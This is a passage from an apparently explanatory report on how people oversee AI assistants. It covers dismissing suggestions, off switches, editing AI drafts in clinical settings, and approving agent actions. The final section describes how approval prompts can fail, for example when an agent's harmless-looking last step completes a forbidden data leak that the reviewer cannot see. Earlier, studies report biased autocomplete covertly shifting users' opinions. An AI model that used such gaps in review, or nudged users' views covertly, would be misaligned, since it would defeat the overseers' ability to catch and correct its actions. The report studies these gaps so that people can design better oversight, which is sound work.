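The utilities are hard to set as well. LookOut came with default values, which users could replace, or they could choose the thresholds for asking and acting directly. *Bayesphone*, one of Horvitz's later projects, asked people to put a value on the disruption of a phone ringing in different kinds of meetings. Most people have some idea of how much a ringing phone bothers them. Maya would find it much harder to put a value on L, because she has little experience of cancellations she never noticed, and part of the loss falls on colleagues. The value matters a good deal, since at d = 0.95, raising L from 25 to 100 raises the threshold from 0.63 to 0.85.

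Usage data may not settle these questions. Tang and colleagues note that a system that stays silent can't observe whether the user needed help. Unnoticed errors leave a similar gap in the data. Maya won't undo a cancellation she doesn't know about, so it looks the same in the assistant's records as one she was happy with. A team that counts only undone actions as errors will overestimate p and may conclude that users catch every mistake.

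The burden a question puts on the user is no easier to measure. Dong and colleagues deducted the same number of points for each question, although the tenth in an hour is probably more annoying than the first. Even with this fixed penalty, their method asked too many questions when the penalty was high. At 0.20 points per question in the mixed game, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0.

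Timing matters too. Horvitz found that people wanted more time with longer messages before accepting help, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with them. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, notes that earlier decision-theoretic work predicted that timing would matter but did not measure its effect.

### When a more reliable system gets less checking

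The formula treats p and d as separate numbers, but raising p may lower d. In Dell'Acqua's formal model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people have less incentive to make an effort as the AI they work with becomes more accurate. Similarly, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon indicates that as errors become rarer, an organization has to pay people more to keep looking for them.

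The experimental evidence is mixed on whether people catch fewer errors when a system is more reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study in which people detected more failures when a system was less reliable. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared aids that were 65% and 90% reliable in a task where people chose uncrewed vehicles. When the display showed the aid's calculations in detail, people rejected less of the bad advice from the more reliable aid, but there was no significant difference overall.

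If d falls, a more accurate system can be worth less to its user. Suppose an update raises the assistant's accuracy from 90% to 97%, and Maya, who used to catch 90% of its errors, now catches only half. With the other figures unchanged, she would miss 1.5 errors per 100 actions instead of 1, and the average saving per action would fall from about 0.36 minutes to 0.21.

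## Dismissing an AI suggestion or turning a feature off

If an AI system only makes suggestions, a wrong suggestion should do no harm unless the person accepts it. Suppose Maya's assistant can no longer cancel meetings itself but keeps offering to. She can ignore an offer, reject it, ask for fewer offers like it, or switch the feature off.

| Act | Typical design | Cost to the user | What the system may infer |
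|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | Grey text that disappears as the person types, or a card that closes after a few seconds | A moment's attention | The person didn't want the suggestion, though she may not have seen it |
| Rejecting | An Escape key or a close button | Reading the suggestion and taking an action | The suggestion was bad, though perhaps only the timing was |
| Suppressing similar suggestions | A "not interested" button, or a snooze button that stops suggestions for a set time | Finding the control, and losing some suggestions she would have liked | She dislikes the topic or the source, or is busy |
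| Switching off | A setting for one feature or for all AI features | Finding every relevant setting, and losing the good suggestions with the bad | She doesn't want the feature at all |

### Ignoring and rejecting

Code editors and email programs often show a suggestion as grey text ahead of the cursor. The person presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to dismiss it. Ignoring a suggestion takes no extra keystrokes, but it still takes attention. Three programmers in *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study of GitHub's coding assistant, had turned the assistant off before the study began, and all three mentioned that its constant suggestions were distracting.

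Software often records ignoring a suggestion and rejecting it as the same thing. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), Copilot logged a rejection when the programmer pressed Escape or typed something that differed from the suggestion. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a coding plugin that reports a suggestion as not accepted if the programmer doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, even if the programmer has stepped away.

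Even a deliberate rejection is hard to interpret. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) gives two plausible reasons for rejecting a suggestion: the model couldn't produce a good one, or the programmer didn't want one at that moment. A rejected suggestion may also have been useful. It might remind a programmer of a function's name but get the details wrong, so she types the line herself.

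### Suggestions that interrupt

A proactive assistant offers help without waiting for a request, so people have to dismiss more suggestions. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested one with 15 professional developers over five days of ordinary work. The assistant showed a small notice, and the developer could open the suggestion, dismiss the notice or ignore it. The researchers recorded 229 notices, which appeared in three situations:

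- After a commit, when a developer had just saved a finished batch of changes, they opened 52% of the suggestions.
- After an unclear request to the AI, they opened 46%, dismissed 23% and ignored 31%.
- After turning down an edit by the AI, they opened 31% and dismissed 62%.

In the last of these situations, the assistant treated a rejection as a sign that the developer might want an alternative or an explanation. Developers mostly wanted neither, and one compared the notices to advertising. In earlier interviews, developers had told the researchers that they often rejected suggestions because they were switching tasks, not because they disliked the suggestions.

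Developers took 45 seconds on average to accept or copy a proactive suggestion, compared with 101 seconds when they had asked for one. Kuo and colleagues see this as a gain in efficiency. But they didn't collect the developers' code, so they can't rule out that developers checked the proactive suggestions less carefully. Only 27% of participants rated the suggestions as reliable.

In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had 65 students each program for 20 minutes with an ordinary chatbot and 20 minutes with one of three proactive assistants. All three assistants increased the amount of work completed, by roughly 12% to 18%. Two of them waited at least 20 seconds between sets of suggestions, and 80% and 90% of the students who used them preferred them to the chatbot. The third waited only five seconds, showed five suggestions at a time instead of three, and left out some of the instructions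 that guided the model. Only 47% preferred that one. Because it differed in several ways, the experiment doesn't show how much the timing contributed to the lower preference.

Chen and colleagues counted 69 suggestions that students accepted and only six that they rejected with the delete button. Students also opened, copied or previewed many suggestions without pressing the accept or delete button, so a developer who relied on explicit rejections would learn little about what they disliked. Some students found the buttons unnecessary or distracting, and several wanted to choose when the assistant was on, which the experiment didn't allow.

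Pu, Lazaro and Xia (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, found a similar trade-off with 18 participants. Participants worked more efficiently with proactive help than with an assistant that only answered prompts, but the proactive help also disrupted their work. The disruption was smaller when the interface showed where the AI was working and what it was doing.

### What a system learns from rejections

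Some products train their models on acceptances and rejections. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the code editor Cursor does this with a feature that handles over 400 million requests a day. In their simplified example, the model earns 0.75 points for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, loses 0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected score for showing a suggestion is:

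0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

If a rejected suggestion carries a penalty (C) of 0.25 and an accepted one a benefit (B) of 0.75, the model should show a suggestion when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. This is Horvitz's threshold, C / (C + B). Cursor's scoring is more complicated and takes the length of the suggestion into account. The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

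Here, though, p is the probability that the programmer accepts the suggestion, not that the suggestion is right. If she accepts a line with a bug she hasn't noticed, the reward is the same 0.75 points as for a correct line. Training on acceptances can reduce interruptions, but it can't teach the model to avoid errors that users miss.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a different problem with acceptance rates. Focusing on them could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much of the accepted text programmers keep. This penalizes errors they soon find and delete, but text with an unnoticed error stays in the code and still counts in the suggestion's favour.

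### Asking for fewer suggestions of a kind

A "not interested" button is meant to affect later suggestions as well as the current one, so the system has to infer what the person objected to. Someone who presses it on a cooking video may dislike cooking, that particular cook, or seeing the tenth pasta recipe of the day. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people try to influence recommendations, found that the button was the most common form of explicit feedback, reported by 21 participants. One of them thought that marking many similar posts this way brought more variety, so pressing the button doesn't always mean disliking the topic. A snooze button requires no such inference because it only pauses suggestions, but they return whether or not they have improved.

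*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study published by Firefox maker Mozilla, tested whether such buttons work on YouTube, using data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension. The extension added a button for rejecting a recommended video. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to groups, and pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the group, or none in a control group. The researchers then checked whether YouTube went on to recommend similar videos. In an example from Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed*, if someone rejected an anti-vaccine video, another anti-vaccine video would count as an unwanted recommendation, but a cat video wouldn't.

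Engadget reported the share of unwanted recommendations that each control prevented:

| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

So even the best control left more than half of the unwanted recommendations in place. Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 participants, 39.3% of whom felt that the controls had no effect on their recommendations, according to DataEthics.eu's *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective*.

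A later audit, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), reached a different conclusion about the same button. It used automated accounts and found "Not interested" the most effective strategy it tested. The results may differ because Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube normally and rejected videos when they felt like it, while a script can reject every video on a topic for hours. YouTube may also have changed its system between the two studies. The 2023 paper also reports that 44% of adult YouTube users in the US didn't know such buttons existed, so many people wouldn't benefit from them however well they worked.

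Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, also used automated accounts to audit TikTok's main feed. They had one account watch videos about a topic to signal an interest in it, then copied its viewing history to new accounts to compare different reactions from the same starting point. In a test with cooking videos, each account saw 200 more videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed if the account kept watching cooking videos, 16% if it skipped them, and 4.75% if it marked them "Not Interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from the share in a feed with no personalization.

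The researchers repeated the comparison of skipping with the button five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. The button worked significantly better in 10 of the 15 runs. When accounts went back to watching the topic, it returned in 11 runs after skipping and in 5 after using the button. Whether the topic's return is a fault depends on the person. Someone who starts watching cooking videos again may have changed their mind, but someone trying to give up betting would probably want TikTok to remember the earlier request.

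Real users are likely to get weaker results than these accounts did, because few people would mark every video on a topic. Users also have to find the button, which TikTok puts in the Share menu or behind a long press on the video. Kaplan and colleagues point out that a change can be statistically significant and still fall short of what users expect.

### Switching the feature off

An off switch removes the need to judge each suggestion. Microsoft's guideline on global controls calls for such settings, but products differ widely in what they offer.

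After a public backlash against plans for AI in the browser, Firefox added a switch that lets users turn off all or some of its AI features. In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, Mozilla's chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo (2026), reports that about 1% of users turned everything off and 3% turned off specific features in the months after the launch. Most people found features such as translation useful, but users were more likely to turn off features closer to generative AI.

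Enzor-DeMeo warns against concluding that people who leave AI on love it, and argues that the option to turn it off matters even to people who don't use that option. These figures also don't distinguish people who decided to leave AI on from people who don't know about the switch.

Microsoft's controls are more scattered. According to Morgan's *How to remove AI from your life*, an October 2026 guide from the consumer organization Which?, people with a personal account can turn Copilot off in the desktop versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint, but they have to do it separately in each program and on each device. People with a work or school account may not see the option, because their organization's setup determines which controls they get. An employee who distrusts the suggestions may then have to keep dismissing them one by one.

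Users also need to know what a switch covers. In October 2026, Microsoft was testing a switch in its Edge browser for AI that runs on the user's device. Vivek (2026), in *Microsoft may finally let you turn off some of Edge’s AI*, reported that it was unclear which features the switch would turn off. A user who assumed it covered everything might stop watching for AI output that remained.

Turning a feature off doesn't necessarily remove what it has already produced. Recall, a Windows feature that saves snapshots of what the user has been doing, has one control to stop saving them and another to delete those already saved.

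### When there is nothing to dismiss

Suppose the assistant also sorts Maya's mail, and it puts Tom's next message, "I can make Thursday after all", in a low-priority folder. The output is a decision not to show her something, so no card appears for her to ignore or reject. A "not interested" button doesn't help, because it applies only to items the system has shown.

Two of the four acts can still help if she uses them in advance. She can turn sorting off, which also brings back all the unimportant mail, or make an exception for Tom's messages if she guesses that the assistant might misjudge them.

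A designer can make the omission visible by listing the hidden messages, perhaps with a daily count. Maya could then find Tom's message and move it back, provided she opened the list. This works for an inbox with 12 hidden messages, but is much less practical for a video feed or a web search, where the system leaves out millions of items, too many for anyone to look through.

Rankings can influence people in the same way. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments from 2015 in which biased search results shifted people's opinions and voting intentions without their realizing it, by as much as 80% in some demographic groups. Each result in a biased ranking might be accurate and relevant, and a reader who closed one bad page would still be choosing from that ranking.

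Suppressing suggestions can hide things the person wants. Someone who marks baking videos "Not Interested" may still like other recipes. If TikTok removes those too, she can't easily tell. The TikTok audit wouldn't reveal this loss, because it counted any fall in cooking videos as a sign that the button worked.

### When a rejected suggestion still has an effect

Experiments with opinionated writing assistants suggest that dismissing an output doesn't always stop it from having an effect, because reading it may be enough to influence someone.

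In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, and others had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. In *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, Waldron (2023) reports that people with an assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

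Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two experiments, published in 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another received autocomplete suggestions favouring testing, each about 24 words long, and could accept them by pressing Tab. To test whether the AI's arguments alone would have the same effect, the researchers had a third group read a list of them before writing.

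Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that people who wrote with autocomplete held attitudes nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. A list of arguments had a weaker effect than autocomplete.

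That last result matters most for dismissal, but it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. The researchers randomly assigned people to the assistant, but participants chose whether to accept its suggestions. Some may have accepted nothing because they already supported testing and had plenty to say. The second experiment partly addresses this problem, because the researchers had measured people's opinions weeks earlier. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their views moved towards the AI's position, while the control group's did not. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that the shift across topics also occurred among people who used none of the suggested text.

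Most participants who saw the biased suggestions considered the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. In the second experiment, the researchers told some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift.

Warnings of bias may work better when the persuasion is obvious. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested conversations in which a chatbot challenged people's economic misconceptions, and found the chatbot less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. People in such conversations can see that the chatbot is arguing with them, whereas autocomplete presents the argument as a possible ending to their own sentence. This could explain the difference in results, but the studies also used different topics and warnings.

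The autocomplete experiments measured only short-term effects and weren't designed to establish how the influence works. Still, they suggest that some autocompletions influence a writer as soon as she reads them, so pressing Escape keeps the words out of her essay but doesn't prevent the influence. Showing suggestions only when she asks for them would at least let her form a view first.

Turning an AI assistant off may not stop people from repeating its errors. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people classified images in a simulated medical diagnosis task with the help of biased AI recommendations. When they later did the task without the AI, they kept making the same kind of error.

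## Editing AI drafts and correcting AI mistakes

Correcting a bad suggestion lets Maya keep the useful parts, whereas dismissing it leaves her to do the work herself. Suppose her assistant now only writes drafts, and it answers Tom's message with "No problem, Tom. I'll cancel Thursday's review and look for a new date." The draft is wrong about the review, which Maya wants to go ahead without him. It also leaves out a request for his budget figures, which she needs by Wednesday because he won't be there to present them.

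### Ways to correct a draft

Maya can edit the text herself, replacing the second sentence and adding a request for the figures. To do this, she has to know what is wrong and what should replace it. In a long document, she also has to find every other passage the change affects.

Some assistants offer several replies to choose from. Choosing takes less effort than writing, but it works only if one of the options is right. If the assistant misunderstands Tom and offers Maya three replies, all three may cancel the review in different words, and she may simply pick the friendliest.

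Maya can also keep part of the output and discard the rest. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from UC San Diego Health. The AI drafted a reply telling a patient with knee and elbow pain that the elbow might need an x-ray or physical therapy. The physician kept only the opening sentence, about the knee, and wrote that an x-ray was unlikely to show much unless the patient had injured the elbow. The remaining parts still have to fit together. If Maya changed only the words about cancelling, Tom would read that the review was going ahead and that she was looking for a new date.

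Asking again saves typing, but if Maya only tells the assistant to keep the meeting, the new draft will probably still leave out the budget figures.

Finally, the error may come from a stored preference. Perhaps Maya once cancelled a meeting when the only other participant dropped out, and the assistant saved this as a rule for all meetings. Maya then has to delete the rule as well as fix the reply to Tom. If she fixes only the reply, the assistant will make the same error the next time someone drops out, and she may miss it.

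### Reading a draft and noticing what it leaves out

How much safer a draft is than an automatic action depends on how well the person reads it. Suppose the assistant writes 100 replies and gets five wrong. If Maya reads 80% of the replies carefully and spots 70% of the errors in those, she catches 56% of all the errors, and about two wrong replies still go out.

Software can't easily make people read a draft, even if it makes them open it. In the San Diego system, the software added a default statement to replies that started from a draft, saying that the named physician had "reviewed and edited" the reply. Because the statement was automatic, patients can't tell from it how carefully the physician checked the reply.

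Even careful reading works less well for omissions than for wrong statements. Maya can see the words "I'll cancel Thursday's review" and disagree with them, but nothing on the screen reminds her of the missing budget figures. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the clinical note. To find an omission, the clinician has to recognize what is absent.

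Omissions also accounted for most of the errors in the studies reviewed. The AI left out clinically relevant content from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcript, while 1.47% of the sentences in the notes contained invented information. About 17% of the omissions and 44% of the invented sentences were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Because a transcript is usually much longer than the note, a clinician would probably still face more serious omissions than serious inventions.

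An omission can be very short. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) reports a prescription for the painkiller oxycodone that was missing the abbreviation "PRN", meaning "as needed". The physician had dictated a dose every four hours as needed, but the final note said every four hours. The shortened instruction is a normal one, and neither a professional transcriptionist nor the physician who signed the note restored "PRN".

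### Corrections can increase use without improving accuracy

The option to correct an AI's output can make people more willing to use it, even if their corrections don't help. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict high school students' percentile ranks on a math test from nine facts about each student. Participants earned more for more accurate forecasts. Most of them had to choose between making their own forecasts and using those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

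In the first study, with 288 participants, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In the second study, with 816 participants, 47% of those who couldn't adjust the forecasts chose the model, compared with 71% of those who could adjust them by up to 10 or up to 5 percentiles and 68% of those who could adjust them by up to 2.

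An adjustment of 2 percentiles can correct only a small part of a typical 17.5-percentile error. Participants seem to have wanted some control over the forecast, and it hardly mattered whether they had enough to fix the errors.

Participants who could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts in both studies, because more of them used the model, which was more accurate than their own judgment. The third study, with 818 participants, was a better test of the adjustments themselves. For the first 10 forecasts, Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned people to use the model unchanged, adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, or adjust it freely. People who adjusted it freely made significantly larger errors than those who used it unchanged. Limited adjustment made no significant difference to errors.

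For the next 10 forecasts, participants chose a method themselves:

| Method chosen | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Own forecasts | 24.5 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |

The difference between the last two rows is not statistically significant. An employer who wants staff to use a good model therefore has a reason to let them make small changes, but the experiments don't show that people can find and correct the model's mistakes.

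Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this directly using the same task with 292 participants in Switzerland. People chose between recommendations from the model and from another person, which were about equally accurate. Being able to adjust the recommendations made them 7 percentage points more likely to choose the model, but it also slightly raised the average error of the final forecasts, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

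Participants adjusted badly wrong recommendations less often than others (60% of those off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the rest), and when they did adjust them, they made smaller changes. This may be because a student can do far better than the model predicts without anything in their profile suggesting it, so participants have no reason to single out that forecast.

Being able to make corrections may also lead people to check less. In the third study by Dietvorst and colleagues, 30% of participants who had been able to adjust the model in the first round chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who hadn't. Participants who had been able to adjust the model also had more confidence in it relative to themselves. Part of this difference may have arisen because people who had to use the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own in the first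 round, so they never saw how badly they would have done. But the result fits the survey by Li and colleagues, in which participants trusted a product more if it had editable layouts.

In both sets of experiments, people had the same information as the model. Dietvorst and colleagues note that larger adjustments can improve accuracy when people know something important that the algorithm doesn't. Physicians who answer messages from their own patients often have such knowledge.

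### AI-drafted replies to patients

Many hospitals let patients message their doctors through an online portal, and message volume rose sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some hospitals now use AI to draft the replies. In a typical setup, health record software from the company Epic sends the message and parts of the patient's record to a language model. The clinician sees the message with the draft and clicks either "start with draft" or "start blank reply".

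Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in 2023. When a draft was available, they started from it 20% of the time on average. The rate was 44% for primary care pharmacists and 15% for primary care physicians and advanced practitioners. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, report 12% use in another deployment. In a third, use was 17.5% at first and 35.8% at a follow-up that also included nurses.

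Clinicians may start from an AI draft but keep little of its text. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) compared drafts with the replies that 100 clinicians sent at a Dutch university hospital in 2024. The clinicians couldn't send a draft directly because the hospital required them to review it first. They started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, but in more than half of those, less than 10% of the text matched. The researchers suspect that some clinicians clicked on the draft by accident. Only about a quarter of all replies kept a meaningful amount of the AI's text.

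Clinicians also tend to edit the drafts they use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "near-universal need for clinician edits" in real deployments. At one hospital covered by Hu and colleagues, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

Reading and editing the drafts takes up much of the time they might save. In San Diego, Tai-Seale and colleagues compared 52 physicians who received drafts with 70 who didn't. With drafts, physicians spent 21.8% longer reading before they began to reply and wrote replies 17.9% longer, with no significant change in the time spent writing. The Dutch clinicians spent 153 seconds on a reply that kept a meaningful part of the draft and 157 seconds on one they started from scratch. Researchers at New York University, however, found a saving of about 20 seconds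 per reply, or 7%, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, though reviewing and editing might offset it.

Drafts may still be worth having. At Stanford, Garcia and colleagues found that clinicians' average mental workload score fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale after they got access to AI drafts. The study had no control group, and the averages cover the 73 people who answered surveys both before and after.

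The drafts need checking. In a study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, physicians judged that about 7% of drafts written for hypothetical cancer patients carried a risk of severe harm or death. More recently, Dartmouth researchers used 146,000 real portal conversations to compare AI replies with what physicians would write. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports that the drafts often ran too long, skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) adds that they often missed clinical context. Skipping follow-up questions is a particular problem because the patient's answers might have changed the advice.

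The low rates of use and heavy editing could mean that clinicians catch most of these problems. The deployment studies can't confirm this because they measured clicks, time and changes to the text, but not the errors that reached patients. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues say their results imply safe use, but a clinician can rewrite half of a draft to make it warmer and still miss a wrong dose.

### What physicians did with faulty drafts

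Biro and colleagues tested error detection in a 2025 simulation, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. They asked 20 practising primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to common patient messages. Four of the drafts contained significant errors:

- a misspelled medication name
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
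- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

At least 65% of the physicians missed any given error, so the average physician missed at least 2.6 of the four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one physician caught and corrected all four errors.

If at least 65% of the physicians missed the error in each faulty draft and at most 45% sent the draft untouched, then at least 20% edited it but left the error in. A high rate of editing is therefore poor evidence that people are catching errors, which matters for interpreting the hospital data.

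For the child with ketoacidosis, the draft omitted the diagnosis and gave generic advice about stomach viruses, which would have been reasonable for many children with similar complaints. To catch the error, physicians had to think of the diagnosis themselves, and only five of the 20 did.

Seeing the draft first may have made this harder. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw the model's forecast before making their own ended up about 8 percentiles away from it on average, compared with about 19 for people who didn't see it. This anchoring helps when the AI is right. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that incorrect support from a supposed AI system affected people's judgments of defendants.

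Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. A physician who hasn't noticed an error has no reason to lose trust. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made participants less vigilant. Serious errors may well be rarer in practice than four in 18 drafts, which could reduce vigilance further.

The simulation was limited to 20 physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area and used fictitious patients. In their own practices, physicians know many of their patients and can discard a draft, as most do. Medical Economics also doesn't report results for a group that answered the same messages without AI. Some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis anyway, but they probably wouldn't have given outdated vaccine advice if they knew the current guidance.

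So we can't infer from the simulation how many errors reach real patients. Low use of drafts protects patients somewhat, but probably least from errors that are hard to notice, because clinicians are more likely to discard a draft that looks bad than one that reads well but leaves out a diagnosis.

### When review removed most of the errors

Human review of dictated medical notes has worked much better. Zhou and colleagues examined 217 notes that 144 physicians at two US health care organizations dictated in 2016. Software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and counted where the note differed from it at each stage. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly affect the patient's future care, including indirectly through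 billing or a lawsuit.

| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the software | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| Signed by the physician | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists did most of the work, cutting clinically significant errors by 91%. Physicians then removed about half of what was left.

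The transcriptionists' biggest advantage was the recording, which they could replay to settle any doubt about a word. The physicians in the simulation had to work out for themselves what a good answer would contain. The recording also helps with omissions, because a listener hears the missing words. The transcriptionists' edits reduced deletions (words the software had left out) by 94%, almost as much as the 95.5% reduction in wrongly inserted words.

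They also had more time. Edited notes came back after a median of about an hour, although this includes any time spent in a queue. The physicians in San Diego typically spent about half a minute reading a patient's message and another minute replying.

The transcriptionists also had a different role, since editing the text was their job, whereas a physician reviews drafts between patients. The transcriptionists had good reason to expect mistakes too, because 96% of the software's notes contained at least one. Some were obvious, such as "cereal" for "serial", or "neck veins are evaluated" where the physician had said "follow up in 3 to 5" days.

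The transcriptionists also had a narrower task, because they had to reproduce what the physician said without judging whether it was medically right. If a physician had dictated the wrong dose, a perfect transcript would have repeated it, and the researchers would have counted no error. The study is therefore evidence that people can correct a text when they have a reliable original to compare it with, but not that a transcriptionist would have caught the ketoacidosis.

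Physicians in the same study were less thorough. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a blank with question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained these marks, and in three the missing word was clinically significant. Highlighting doubtful passages, which a later section covers, may therefore not be enough if nobody has time to check them.

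Human review reduced the share of notes with significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, which O'Kane and colleagues cite as evidence that it makes a meaningful difference. Most of that improvement came from transcriptionists, whereas with AI scribes the clinician usually does the whole review. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, which is a lot to add to a 15-minute appointment.

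Many clinicians change little in AI-drafted notes. The pilot study *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* had 960 notes with editing data. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the AI's words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across individual physicians. Some of this variation comes from differences between specialties, but some probably comes from how closely each physician reads.

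A note may go unedited because it is accurate or because the physician did not read it properly. A hospital could find out which by comparing a sample of signed notes with the recordings, as Zhou and colleagues did. It would have to keep the recordings long enough to do this, but O'Kane and colleagues say automatic deletion is preferable where appropriate.

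## Approving an action beforehand and stopping one under way

When Maya clicks send on a draft reply, she also approves it. An agent on a long task takes many steps without such a click, so its designers have to decide when a person can review or stop its work. The agent can ask the person to approve each action or a whole plan, or show a preview of the result. The person can also interrupt the agent while it works.

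### What the person has to understand

Suppose Maya tells her assistant, "Tom can't make Thursday, please sort it out," and the assistant misinterprets this as a request to cancel the review. She could prevent the cancellation by rejecting it beforehand or stopping it under way, but either would work only if she understands certain things.

| Control | What Maya sees | What she has to understand |
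|---|---|---|
| Approval of a single action | "Cancel event: Project review?" with buttons to allow or deny | What the action will change, for whom, and whether it fits her request |
| Approval of a plan | A list of steps, such as cancelling the review and proposing new dates | Whether these steps lead to what she wants, and what they leave open |
| Preview | The cancellation notice and its four recipients | How the result differs from the present state |
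| Interruption | A list of actions as they happen, and a stop button | That something is going wrong, and what the assistant has already done |

A preview usually comes with an approval step, since seeing the result in advance is of little use if the user can't refuse it. Coding agents, which write code and run commands on a computer, often preview a file edit as a "diff" of the lines they would add and remove. But according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on a single line.

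A command can be hard to judge before it runs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. A user has to read the script to know what she is approving.

Even an exact description of the action may not be enough for a user to judge whether to approve it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, but several steps earlier the agent filled the file with raw invoice rows. Someone who sees only the last step can't tell that it breaks the instruction.

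### Earlier research on security warnings

People were clicking through security warnings long before AI agents existed. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at warnings and found that activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply after the second exposure and kept falling. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) found that users heeded permission warnings much less by the end of three weeks. The decline was much slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

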